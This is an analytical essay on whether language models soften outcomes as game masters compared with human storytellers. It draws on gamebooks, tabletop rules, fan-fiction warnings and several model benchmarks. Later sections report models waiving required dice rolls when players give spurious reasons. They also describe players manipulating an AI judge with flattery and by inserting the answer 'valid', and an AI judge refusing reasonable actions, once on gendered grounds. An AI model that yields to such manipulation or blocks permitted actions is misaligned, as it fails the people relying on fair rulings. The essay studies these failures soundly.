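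In the horror books, the endings almost always depended on physical safety, and the great majority were bad. In the few good ones, the hero usually woke up and found that it was all a dream. The romances ended well with a kiss, or badly with a crush leaving the party early or a quarrel with a friend. Almost none of these endings affected anyone physically. Adventure and science fiction endings depended on whether the hero was safe and whether the mission succeeded.

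This small study of 12 to 16 books describes the pattern without giving rates. Boyles's difficulty scores varied widely even among books by one author in one series, so three or four books are too few to show how deadly a genre is. The difference in the kind of harm is more convincing, because it follows from what the stories are about.

### The same scale, different losses

A scorer who measures severity only by injury will miss most of what goes wrong in a romance. In one fantasy gamebook from the same collection, the heroine can go back to marry the evil man who acted as her father, hoping that love will reform him. The project rated this ending "okay" because it avoids death and she chooses it freely. It might well be level 3 on the severity scale.

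Here is how the levels could look in three genres, with invented examples:

| Level | Horror | Romance | Court intrigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her torch goes out | He leaves before she can speak to him | The king ignores her petition |
| 2 | A bite heals within a week | They quarrel and make up the next day | She spends a night in the dungeon |
| 3 | She loses a hand | He ends the engagement for good | She loses her title and lands |
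| 4 | She dies | He dies | The king has her executed |

It's better to keep the severity levels the same across genres and record the type of loss separately. If level 4 instead meant the worst thing that normally happens in the genre, a missed kiss could count as severe in a light romance. A model that turned every genre into light romance would then still produce plenty of "severe" outcomes, and the scale would hide the softening.

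The student also noticed that an ending can satisfy the character but disappoint the reader. In one romance, the heroine leaves a party for a sleepover and feels content, but a reader may have wanted her to kiss her crush. This ending would score 0 on the severity scale. Complaints that a story is too tame may be about endings like this, which are dull rather than lenient.

### Games with their own death rates

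Some tabletop games have an attitude to death built into their rules. Five rulebooks cover most of the range: Steve Jackson Games' *Toon* (1984), West End Games' *Paranoia* (1984), Chaosium's *Call of Cthulhu* (1981), Goodman Games' *Dungeon Crawl Classics* (2012) and Cavalry Games' *Ten Candles* (2015).

| Game | Genre | What the rules do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toon* | Cartoon comedy | A character with no hit points left "falls down" and returns after three minutes | 2 at most |
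| *Paranoia* | Dark comedy | Each player has six clones of one character, and the next one replaces the last | 2, or 4 for the final clone |
| *Call of Cthulhu* | Horror | Characters can die, and one who runs out of sanity leaves the player's control for good | 4 |
| *Dungeon Crawl Classics*, opening adventure | Fantasy | Each player runs several untrained villagers, most of whom die | 4 |
| *Ten Candles* | Tragic horror | Every character dies by the end | 4 |

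Counting deaths alone would misrepresent several of these games. If a *Paranoia* player loses four clones in an evening, there are four deaths but no permanent loss, because two clones remain. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a death count can instead understate how severe the outcomes are. If two of ten investigators die and three others go permanently mad, half of them have suffered a level 4 outcome, although the death rate is only 20%.

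*Dungeon Crawl Classics* poses a different problem because players have characters to spare. If four players bring four villagers each, and each villager independently has a 60% chance of dying, an average of 9.6 of the 16 die, but each player has an 87% chance of keeping at least one. A model that copied the 60% death rate in a campaign with one hero per player would be far harsher.

Every character in *Ten Candles* dies whatever the players do, so the death rate can't show whether a game master is harsh or gentle. The players' choices affect only how the characters come to die.

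These games are still useful for testing a model. If the model permanently kills a *Toon* character or lets anyone survive *Ten Candles*, it has broken the rules, and showing this doesn't require a sample of human rulings. *Call of Cthulhu* is less useful here because its rules allow a careful or lucky group to survive.

### Death warnings in fan fiction

Archive of Our Own (AO3) offers a much larger count. Amateurs publish stories there about characters from existing books, films and games, and they must address a set of standard warnings, including Major Character Death.

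AO3 (2025) requires this warning if a character with a major presence in the story is dead by the end. A character who dies and returns in a later chapter doesn't count, which matches how the severity scale treats reversed deaths. A character who died before the story began counts if grief over the death is a major part of the story, even though no choice in the story led to it.

AO3 (2012) counted 459,655 works, of which roughly 18,000 (3.9%) carried the death warning. *[Fandom stats] Warnings, triggers, and squick* (2015) put the share close to 5%.

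Neither figure tells us how often major characters die, because writers can use a label saying that they chose not to warn. Some do this to avoid spoiling a plot twist. About a quarter of the works had this label in 2012, and the true rate depends heavily on what happens in them:

| If a major character dies in... | Share of all works with such a death |
|---|---|
| none of the opt-out works | 3.9% |
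| the same share of them as of other works | 5.2% |
| 20% of them | 8.9% |
| all of them | 28.9% |

These sums assume that the opt-out share is exactly 25%, that no work has both labels (although AO3 allows the combination), and that all other works are labelled accurately. But AO3 admits that missing warnings are a problem, and it never makes anyone remove an unnecessary one.

The label isn't a reliable sign of a hidden death either. Readers of *[Fandom stats] Warnings on AO3* (2013) pointed out that the opt-out box was ticked by default, so some writers may have left it that way. In a survey of readers, Fansplaining's *Five Tropes Fanfic Readers Love (And One They Hate)* found major character death among the themes they most often rejected. A writer who wants an audience might therefore avoid killing anyone important, or deliberately opt out of warnings to avoid mentioning the death.

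Researchers handle missing warnings in different ways. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) covers 306,111 works and treats the absence of a warning as a clear "no". For a death rate, this would mean using the first row of the table. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) were more careful in their study of violence in *Trigger Warnings*. They took non-violent examples only from works whose writers had stated that no warnings applied, and said they couldn't know the true share of violent works.

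Datasets also define "death" differently. *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2023) sorts writers' own tags into 36 kinds of warning. Its death label includes characters who might die but don't, and excludes grief, which goes under mental health. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) uses passages from the same collection but counts descriptions of grief as death. Both definitions would probably give a higher rate than one limited to major characters who stay dead.

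### Fan fiction by category and fandom

AO3 also lets writers label the relationships in a story. "Gen" usually marks works without a romantic focus, so it can be used to roughly compare romance with everything else. Toastystats (2024), in *[Fandom stats] Where to find Gen on AO3 (January 2024)*, found that Gen works made up 18.1% of works from 2023 but 38.2% of works tagged Canonical Character Death.

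If the 18.1% Gen share also holds for the whole archive, a Gen work is about 2.8 times as likely as another work to have that tag. If the share is nearer 22%, as it was in 2014, the ratio is about 2.2. Either way, this kind of death seems considerably less common in romantic stories. But "canonical" means the death comes from the original book or film, so the fan writer often didn't choose it. Horror works are also unusually likely to be Gen (34.4%), which may account for some of the difference.

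A fandom, meaning all the works based on one source, is a poorer substitute for genre. *Coping-Fanfictions und ihre Anteile an Fandoms* (Ketter and Kohls, 2025) compares how often six tags, including Death, appear in ten fandoms. Ketter and Kohls chose fandoms as different as possible, from Harry Potter, with 504,877 works, to George Orwell's *1984*, with 259. Fiction about real women footballers had the lowest share for every tag, and they suspect that writers are more inhibited when writing about real people.

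For the Death tag, though, the fandoms' average distance from the mean was only about 20% to 30% of the mean. If the mean share were 10%, a typical fandom would be two or three percentage points away from it. One likely reason for this small spread is that each fandom contains many genres, such as comedies, romances and tragedies about the same characters.

A researcher could calculate rates by genre from data that AO3 released in 2021. According to *An Archive of Pining Stats*, the release lists 7,269,693 works with their tags, their length and whether they are complete. The researcher could compare the share of death warnings in works tagged Horror with the share in works tagged Romance, and report opt-out works separately. Leaving out unfinished works would make sense, because their writers may be saving a death for the last chapter, and so would comparing stories of similar length.

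The comparison should also use works from the same years. AO3's warning for graphic violence appeared on 3.7% of works in 2012 and 7.3% of works in the later collection by Wolska and colleagues. Stories may have become more violent, or writers may have become more careful about warnings.

Even clean figures would show how often major characters die per story, so they could help rank genres but couldn't serve as a target for a model's rulings.

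### One model, two verdicts

Suppose human game masters kill a character after 30% of risky choices in horror games and 1% in romances, while a model does so after 10% in both. These are invented figures, and the gap is the softening gap at level 4:

| Choices tested | Human rate | Model rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror only | 30% | 10% | +20 points |
| Romance only | 1% | 10% | −9 points |
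| Half of each | 15.5% | 10% | +5.5 points |
| 31% horror, 69% romance | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The model is much too gentle for horror and ten times too deadly for romance. A test with equal numbers of horror and romance games would make it look slightly soft, and the mixture in the last row would make it look perfect. Making the model harsher everywhere would improve its horror games but make its romances worse. The fault is that the model doesn't respond to genre, and only separate rates for each genre reveal this.

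### Building a reference for one genre

A genre's name isn't enough to set a reference rate, since *Ten Candles* and a children's ghost story are both horror. A short brief works better, such as "This is a ghost story for adults. Characters can die, and reckless choices usually have permanent consequences." The human game masters and the model should both get this brief as part of the matched scenario.

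The brief should say what the characters stand to lose and whether death is possible. It shouldn't give a percentage, because the rulings would then mostly show whether people can follow an instruction.

Researchers could also test how much the brief matters by giving Mara's rooftop jump to eighty game masters, telling half that it comes from a horror game and half that it comes from a romantic comedy. If the first group killed or crippled her far more often, genre would have changed the ruling as well as the choice of dangers. If the two groups ruled similarly, most of the difference between genres would come from what the characters attempt, and the same reference rate might work for both genres.

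Using a separate reference rate for each genre requires more data. With forty rulings on each side, the 95% margin in the earlier example was about 17 percentage points. Spreading those forty evenly over four genres would leave ten rulings a side in each comparison and a margin of about 34 points. Keeping the original margin in every genre would take 160 rulings on each side in total. A researcher with a small budget should probably study only one or two genres, with enough rulings in each.

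The rulings for each genre should also come from several game masters and more than one game. Otherwise the "horror rate" may just be the rate for *Call of Cthulhu*, or for one game master who kills characters unusually often.

### Mixed, unstated and changing genres

Averaging the reference rates of two genres is a poor way to judge a mixture of them. If the rates are 30% and 1%, the average is 15.5%. But in a gothic romance, servants and villains might die often while the lovers always survive, so a player who controls one of the lovers would expect a rate near 1%. The best solution is to collect human rulings for the mixed genre itself and record which character suffers each loss.

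Leaving mixed cases out is simpler. In Fansplaining's *Femstats February*, the statistician behind Toastystats excluded almost all works with more than one type of romantic pairing, because a label might refer only to a background couple. This makes the groups cleaner, but the results don't apply to mixtures. When no suitable reference exists, a researcher can compare the model with both parent genres. A model milder than both is probably soft by any reasonable standard, though the gothic romance shows that a mixture can have its own rules.

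Many chatbot games have no stated genre. A player types "I enter the old house", and the model's reply determines whether the house contains a ghost or a long-lost sweetheart. Several people could read the player's opening messages, without the model's replies, and say which genre they would expect. If six out of ten say horror and four say romance, the expected death rate is 0.6 × 30% plus 0.4 × 1%, or 18.4%. Averaging is reasonable here because the uncertainty is about which genre the player wants. Because the two rates differ so much, it would be wise to report the gap for each genre as well.

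These readers should not see the model's replies. A model could turn the haunted house into a cosy mystery and then rule exactly as a human would in a cosy mystery. If readers chose the genre from the whole transcript, the gap would be zero, even though the player had asked for a ghost story.

If the players ask for a break from the horror during a session, the reference should change from that point on. With ten risky choices before the change and ten romantic ones after it, the expected number of deaths is 3.1, compared with 6 if the whole session counted as horror. But if the model introduces a comic misunderstanding just as the werewolf reaches the hero, the horror reference should still apply to the outcome, because the player made the choice that led there in a horror game.

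## Human and machine stories written from the same premise

Films, gamebooks and fan fiction show what human storytellers do, but comparing them with a model works best when both start from the same premise. Several studies have done this for prose by giving a model the premise or opening of a human story and comparing the results. Nobody plays these stories, so they can't be used to measure a softening gap, but they can show whether models avoid bad endings by default.

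### Stories that end badly

In one early comparison, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 plot summaries of recent English-language films from Wikipedia. They left out well-known films, which GPT-4 might have memorized during training, and changed the names in the rest. GPT-4 then wrote its own summary from each film's altered title, opening situation and genre.

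The researchers sorted the plots into seven story arcs, which describe how the hero's fortunes rise and fall. They adapted the arcs from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Sixteen people with training in English or experience in story analysis labelled 440 of the summaries. Three people read each summary and answered short questions to help them choose an arc. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but they still disagreed about quite a few plots.

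| Arc | Hero's fortunes | Human summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches | Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs make up 23.9% of the human summaries and 3.0% of GPT-4's. The share of bad endings may be higher for both, because a third arc, Icarus, is a rise followed by a sharp fall. Man in a Hole, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again, was the most common arc in both sets, but GPT-4 used it more than half of the time.

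If the 440 summaries were split about evenly, GPT-4 wrote roughly three steady falls and the humans 32. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of films is a more plausible explanation, since leaving out well-known films may have removed many crowd-pleasers with happy endings. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the percentages don't describe current models.

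An arc also differs from a severity score. The arc mostly reflects where a character ends up, while the severity score includes what she lost on the way. If Mara shatters her leg in the jump and later retires rich, her story is a Man in a Hole, even though she suffered a level 3 outcome.

GPT-4's plots also reached their major setback and climax earlier than the human plots did. Tian and colleagues observed informally that GPT-4 sometimes introduced these events briefly and resolved them quickly. This would be worth checking in games, because harm that is soon repaired is only level 2, however frightening it seemed.

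When Tian and colleagues built story arcs into the instructions, the diversity of the machine stories improved by 45%. So the original gap between human and machine stories partly reflects what GPT-4 wrote by default, and a role-playing system with detailed instructions might behave differently.

### What a shared premise gives away

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison that used newer models. It took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a collection of published books. A model read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that might have led to it. Five other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals.

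The human authors never saw these prompts. The prompts came from their finished stories, which can distort the comparison in two ways.

A prompt may reveal what happens in the story. The instructions asked for concrete details, which could include a striking event. One prompt, about Dr. Temperance Brennan, a scientist who helps the police examine burned human remains, mentions a personal loss at the medical examiner's office. Any model that follows this prompt will include the loss. If a researcher counted losses, the model would seem to inflict them as readily as the human author, even though the prompt required this one.

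The same prompt also says that the case will permanently change how Brennan sees the living and the dead. Because the prompt states this theme explicitly, a model may well dwell on her inner change more than the original author did. That would exaggerate any difference in how openly the stories discuss their themes.

To study outcomes, it would be better to write prompts that stop before the outcome, and to have someone check that they don't hint at it.

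### How the trouble is resolved

Russell and colleagues examined whether a machine-written story can be identified from its plot alone. They used a model to compare outlines of 600 stories and generate questions about them, such as whether the hero's own choice decides the ending. After removing duplicates, they had 304 features, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the stories on them. In a check on 12 stories, its answers matched those of two human readers slightly better than the readers' answers matched each other.

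Thirty "core" features separated human stories from those of all five models. These are the ones closest to endings, costs and moral ambiguity, with the five models averaged:

| Feature | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The story treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
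| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Continuity of the main chain of cause and effect (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Investment in characters before serious danger (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

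The second row looks most like softening. Mara might realise that she no longer wants to steal instead of being caught by the watch, and the story could end there without any consequences for her. But a story that ends in acceptance can also be harsh, for example if she comes to accept that she will never run again.

The first row is just as ambiguous. A hero whose choice decides the ending may choose to die for her friends. The figures on moral ambiguity describe how the hero is portrayed morally, which is separate from what happens to her. A model that portrays every hero as clearly in the right may be less likely to punish one, but the study didn't test this.

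None of the core features records whether anyone dies, gets hurt or suffers a permanent loss, but this doesn't show that humans and models treat their characters equally harshly. To count as core, a feature had to differ between human and machine stories by at least 0.20, which is 20 percentage points for a yes-or-no question. If a major character died in 30% of human stories and 15% of machine stories, the feature would not count as core, even though the human rate would be twice as high.

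Claude's stories escalated less than those of the humans or any other model, meaning that the intensity of events rose less over the story. Only Claude stood out, so this isn't evidence that machine stories in general escalate too little. A story can also escalate little without being gentle, for example if it opens with a massacre and stays grim.

A grim story needn't have a grim outcome. Gemini's settings were the bleakest of all, with 88% labelled bleak and oppressive, yet its endings were the tidiest.

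### Endings that settle the hero's fate

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of characters, also discusses tidy endings. It used 200 human stories from a Reddit forum, 50 from each of four genres. As in StoryScope, a model inferred a prompt from each story. Eight models then wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts, and a model classified every protagonist in eight ways.

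One of the eight was closure, which is whether a character's story reaches a clear resolution (closed) or leaves something important about the character's fate unsettled (open). Most protagonists' stories were open in the human-written fiction and closed in the machine-written fiction. Brei and colleagues conclude that models tend toward safe choices.

A character can have closure without being safe, though. Brei and colleagues class Fred Weasley from the *Harry Potter* books as a closed character, partly because he dies. Their example of an open character is Draco Malfoy, who survives with an uncertain future.

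Open endings also cause trouble for anyone counting severe outcomes. Suppose people and a model each write 100 stories about Mara's jump, and some of the stories end with her in mid-air. The numbers are invented:

| | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that end in mid-air | 60 | 20 |
| Stories that show what happens | 40 | 80 |
| Severe outcomes shown | 12 | 16 |
| Severe outcomes as a share of all stories | 12% | 16% |
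| Severe outcomes as a share of stories that show what happens | 30% | 20% |

The model looks harsher if we count all the stories and softer if we count only those with a known outcome. The second rate makes more sense, but it isn't perfect, because writers may be more likely to leave the ending open when the outcome would be fatal. A study should report both rates and the share of open endings.

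The evidence for the difference in closure is decent but imprecise. On a test set of 100 stories, the classifier labeled 25% of protagonists closed, while human annotators labeled 41% closed. The classifier therefore misses many closed characters, and the human stories may have fewer open endings than its results suggest. The difference between human and machine stories is probably more reliable because the same classifier was used for both, though its error rate could still differ between them.

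The models were also small or old by late-2026 standards. The open ones, from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, had at most 70 billion parameters, and the eighth was GPT-4o-mini. Within this range, larger models produced much the same kinds of characters as smaller ones. Russell and colleagues compared people with newer models and also found people more comfortable with ambiguous endings, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to weak models.

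Only 3% of the prompts produced the same closure label every time a model wrote a story from them. A single story is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually handles a premise, and anyone testing rulings should likewise run the same situation many times.

### Which humans to compare with

How far a model departs from human writing also depends on whose writing it is. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo with three groups of human writers. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences, had the model continue it, and compared the continuation with the author's own text. They tested the model at four stages of its training, and the figures here are for the final stage.

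A program labelled each sentence with its main emotion. Li and colleagues counted a sentence as highly charged if that emotion was surprise, curiosity, confusion or realisation, or a form of conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust).

| Source of the stories | Number of stories | Highly charged sentences, human text | Shortfall in the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker*, a magazine of professional fiction | 3,023 | 41.0% | About 20 points |
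| Tell Me A Story, written to prompts in workshops | 230 | 26.5% | About 7 points |
| StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish | 100 | 23.2% | About 6 points |

The model's share was roughly a fifth in all three cases and varied by only 3.3 points, so nearly all the variation in the last column comes from the human stories. Someone who compared the model only with *The New Yorker* would report that it halves the emotional charge of human fiction, but would report a much smaller problem if they compared the same model only with StoryStar.

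Measurement error probably doesn't explain these gaps. The program agreed with the reference labels for only 66% of test sentences, but Li and colleagues argue that such errors make human and machine text look more alike. Their simulations suggest the true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones.

Whether the model seems to soften a story depends on which emotion is measured. In the *New Yorker* continuations, 20.0% of sentences in the human text expressed conflict, compared with 7.7% in the model's. But the model's text had more sadness and loss (10.9% compared with 8.6%) and more fear and nervousness (10.3% compared with 8.0%). A researcher who used conflict to measure harm would find the model too gentle, while one who used sadness or fear would find it slightly too harsh.

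None of these emotions measures severity. If Mara slips on a pigeon and falls to her death in the middle of a joke, the passage may contain no grief. A melancholy story about the end of summer can be sad in every line and score 0 for severity.

### From prose to play

The biggest problem with using any of these studies to judge a game master is that the stories have no player. Even with a shared premise, each writer chooses both the action and its result, so death totals can differ because one writer has characters take risks more often. For example, humans might have Mara jump in 60 of 100 stories, while the model has her jump in 20. If both kill her after 30% of the jumps and never otherwise, she dies in 18 of the humans' stories and 6 of the model's, although neither is more lenient.

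Stories could also understate how much a model softens consequences in role-play. A model that writes convincing tragedies might still run a lenient game, because a player wants things and can complain. The model may over-comply with the player's wishes, which has no direct equivalent when it writes a story and nobody replies.

Several findings are still useful, especially Li and colleagues' finding about the choice of human baseline. It doesn't depend on the stories having a player, so it applies equally to game masters, and it is a reason to choose the human group before looking at the model's results.

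The shortage of downfalls in GPT-4's plots shows only that the model rarely brought characters to ruin when it controlled the whole story. If this tendency carries over to games, and if newer models share it, it should be easiest to see in what the game master controls, such as which dangers appear and what the villains want, rather than in rulings on the players' actions.

If models tend to resolve stories through understanding, as the StoryScope results suggest, their villains may be too easy to persuade, and a fight in which the hero should have lost something may end in a heartfelt conversation. This is only a guess, but counting how often enemies in transcripts give up after a speech would be an easy way to check it.

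The findings on closure and emotional charge aren't evidence that models soften consequences, since a story can resolve its plot with a death or describe one in calm language. But they could help explain why some players find a model's stories dull.

The continuation method used by Li and colleagues could come closer to play if researchers cut each story just after a character makes a risky choice, rather than at a fixed percentage, and asked a model what happens next. The model and the human author would then be continuing from the same situation and the same action. Each story would still have only one human outcome, as in a gamebook, written by the author who also invented the choice, as in a film.

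## Human and machine rulings on the same player action

No published study appears to have asked several human game masters and a model to rule on the same player choices, then scored the outcomes for severity. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work on language models and tabletop games in *Seduced by the Narrative*, and complained that hardly anyone had tested models as referees in story-driven games.

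The CoC-Seduce benchmark is the closest thing to a matched comparison of human and machine rulings. It gives every model the same situation and the same words from the player, and human Keepers checked the reference answers. But it covers only one of a game master's decisions, whether an action in *Call of Cthulhu* needs a roll.

### Roll or no roll

Three models wrote 5,376 player statements for the benchmark. Of these, 4,608 belong to situations that need a roll. The other 768 are controls, in which the character does something routine that should succeed without one. The situations cover 16 skills, such as climbing, picking locks and first aid.

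One published example is very close to Mara's jump. Heavy rain has made a tiled roof slippery, and a wide gap above a rocky courtyard separates the player character from a teahouse balcony. The player's statement comes in four versions:

- **Plain.** The character takes a running start and tries to jump.
- **Claimed expertise.** The character is an imperial scout who is used to rooftop chases, so the jump will be easy.
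- **Spurious reason.** The rain creates surface tension, and feet planted at 45 degrees will use it to carry the character twice as far.
- **Risk played down.** The character successfully leaps across, as if it had already happened.

The roof is equally slippery in all four versions, so the correct ruling is always to roll.

The current results cover 22 models. On average they waived 9.26% of the required rolls. The rate was 3.63% for plain statements and 17.05% when the player offered a spurious reason. The averages hide a wide spread, as this selection shows:

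| Required rolls waived | Plain | Claimed expertise | Spurious reason | Risk played down | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 18.9% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 19.5% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.1% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 1.4% | 10.0% |
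| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 19.0% | 43.1% | 14.3% | 21.2% |

Of the 22 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 waived the smallest share of rolls and GPT-5.4 the largest. Newer models aren't reliably stricter. GPT-5.5 waived far fewer rolls than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro waived 12.3%, more than four times the share waived by the older V3.2.

The Qwen model is the clearest case of persuasion. It evidently could recognise the danger, because it waived only 1 of 1,152 rolls when players stated their actions plainly, but it waived 250 when they gave a spurious reason for the same actions. DeepSeek-R1 has a different problem, since it waived 143 of the 1,152 rolls even when players gave no such reason.

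### Do the errors really run toward leniency?

On the controls, models called for a needless roll 0.08% of the time. That averages less than one needless roll per model, compared with about 427 waived rolls. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are systematically biased toward leniency.

That is probably right, but the test may exaggerate how one-sided the bias is. The instructions for writing the controls ruled out any obstacle, opponent or hazard, so a model was very unlikely to ask for a roll. The other situations had to involve real risk, and three quarters of the statements came with some form of persuasion. A fairer test of strictness would include borderline cases, such as climbing a sturdy ladder in light rain, where a nervous game master might ask for an unnecessary roll.

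A "no roll" ruling is also ambiguous, because the instructions told models to skip the roll both when an action is routine and succeeds and when it is impossible and fails. The models then had to state whether a roll was needed, name the skill and give a reason in at most 30 words. Chen and colleagues count every skipped roll in a dangerous situation as an unearned success. But if a player claims that surface tension will double the length of a jump, a model might rule the jump impossible, skip the roll and let the character fall, which is harsher than rolling. Any such rulings would most inflate the figure for statements with spurious reasons, because those contain the most far-fetched claims. Reading a sample of the models' reasons would show how common such rulings are.

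The error rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the statements. In results for the first 20 models, statements written by Gemini 3.5 Flash led to errors 17.46% of the time, and those written by GPT-5.4 only 2.19%. Argument length doesn't explain the difference, since Claude wrote the longest arguments. Each of the three models also wrote its own situations, so Gemini's may have been less clear about the danger. The 9.26% error rate is an average over these three artificial players, and real players could be more or less persuasive than any of them.

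The setting matters less than Chen and colleagues first thought. An earlier version of their paper reported no errors in the 1920s city and blamed failures elsewhere on gaps in the models' cultural knowledge. In the current tables, the rate of waived rolls is only slightly lower in the 1920s city (8.83%) than in ancient China (10.44%).

### From a waived roll to a softer outcome

Waiving a roll isn't the same as softening its result, although we can work out how one would feed into the other. Let *r* be the chance of a severe outcome if somebody rolls, *w* the share of rolls the model waives and *v* the share human Keepers waive. Assume that a waived roll always means success, and that the model and the Keepers treat failed rolls in the same way. Then

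**gap(3) = *r*(1 − *v*) − *r*(1 − *w*) = *r*(*w* − *v*)**

Suppose a roll on Mara's jump leaves her dead or crippled 30% of the time. The gap after a spurious reason would be:

| | Keepers waive no rolls | Keepers waive 10% | Keepers waive 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (waives 43.1%) | +12.9 points | +9.9 points | +6.9 points |
| Average model (17.05%) | +5.1 points | +2.1 points | −0.9 points |
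| Claude Sonnet 5 (9.4%) | +2.8 points | −0.2 points | −3.2 points |

So the same error rate could make the average model softer or harsher than human Keepers, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the roll. A model could call for every roll, then turn each fatal fall into a sprained ankle, and still get a perfect score on CoC-Seduce. The choice of skill can also make an attempt easier or harder, depending on what the character is good at, and among the first 20 models, about 6% of correctly demanded rolls were for the wrong skill.

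### What the Keepers did

The human part of CoC-Seduce is a set of labels. The writing instructions required every risky situation to need a roll, so the answer was fixed before a Keeper saw it. Expert Keepers then reviewed all the statements and corrected some. A second Keeper independently reviewed everything, and a third checked a random tenth.

This is a sensible way to produce a reliable answer key, but checking an answer is much easier than giving one at the table. A Keeper in a real game hears the argument from a friend, in the middle of a scene, with other players waiting. Chen and colleagues describe no test in which Keepers ruled on the persuasive statements without knowing the intended answer, so there is no human error rate to compare with 17.05%. Giving a few hundred of the statements to Keepers who hadn't worked on the benchmark would be an easy way to get one.

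The human rate might not be close to zero, because game masters have wide discretion over rolls and some like to reward an inventive argument. In another published example, a character wants to lift a brass key from a bootlegger's pocket in a crowded bar, and the player argues that the rhythm of the jazz and the vibration of the dance floor will hide the tug. The physics is dubious, but it seems reasonable that a noisy, crowded room would help a pickpocket. A Keeper might make the roll easier, which CoC-Seduce cannot record because its only possible answers are roll and no roll.

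Chen and colleagues tried to exclude cases on which good Keepers would disagree. They left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because the results vary between Keepers, depending on the personality of the person addressed and the pacing of the drama. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the petitioner who addresses the queen and the hero who insults the king. In those scenes, it would be most useful to have a range of human rulings instead of a single answer key.

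### A judge that players could talk round

Berlaimont and colleagues ran a similar test on the judge, the model that checks players' actions in their automated *Dungeons & Dragons* game. They chose forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from two squares away, and argued for them in eleven ways, including begging, flattery, joking, inventing rules and trying to insert the answer "valid" into the message. With ten prompts per method and 20 runs of each prompt, each model made 2,200 rulings.

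The models mostly refused. Llama 3.3 gave in much more often than the smaller Gemma 2, so model size was again a poor predictor of refusal. No human judge ruled on the same prompts, so this test, like CoC-Seduce, lacks a human baseline.

Some evidence suggests that models can be too strict. In one system, the AI judge refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, while allowing a male character to do the same. All nine experienced players who tried the system had an action rejected, and three of them doubted that the rejections were legitimate. Yet six of the nine thought the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around.

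This evidence is thin because it comes from nine players and small or dated models, but it is plausible that a judge can block reasonable actions and still give in to a player who argues. The scoring needs a separate entry for blocked actions, such as a jump that the model overrules.

### One human narrator

Only one of these projects had a person act as game master and compared the results with those of models. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced NCP-Bench, which turns 100 film synopses into interactive stories. Each story has a list of starting facts, a series of plot steps and a set of "commitments". Some commitments are goals the player must reach, while others set the order of events or a condition that must stay true.

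One model plays a difficult player who tries to skip or undo parts of the plot, and another narrates. A third model ends the session as soon as the narrator contradicts a fact, breaks a commitment or ignores what the player did.

Some of these failures are also softened outcomes, although none of this measures severity. In the story based on *Iron Man*, Tony Stark has to be wounded and captured before he can build his armour. In one illustration, the player announces on the first turn that Stark puts on the armour and flies away. A narrator who accepts this contradicts the starting facts and spares Stark his injury. Ma and colleagues think that models often give way to such claims because they are trying to be helpful. A narrator can also fail by being too harsh. If it killed Stark in the first scene, he could no longer be captured.

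To check that people could do the task, one of the researchers narrated the *Iron Man* story twice, once aiming to resolve it and once aiming to keep it going for as long as possible:

| Narrator | Turns | Plot steps reached (of 13) | Commitments met (of 12) | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, aiming to resolve the story | 19 | 13 | 7 | Success |
| Human, aiming to last | 100 | 5 | 1 | Reached the turn limit |
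| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 1 | 1 | Ignored the player's action |
| HiAgent, a model with added memory | 32 | 1 | 0 | Contradicted a fact |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Contradicted a fact |
| Four other models | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 to 2 | Contradicted a fact or broke a commitment |

In the first session, the researcher handled all 19 of the player's interventions. The score was 7 out of 12 because the other five commitments were still open at that point; none had failed. A session succeeds when the player has reached every required goal and the narrator has broken nothing.

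The pilot was meant to show that the task is possible, and one success is enough for that. The facts and commitments of this story don't contradict each other in a way that would make any narrator fail, so the models' failures on it can't be blamed on an impossible task.

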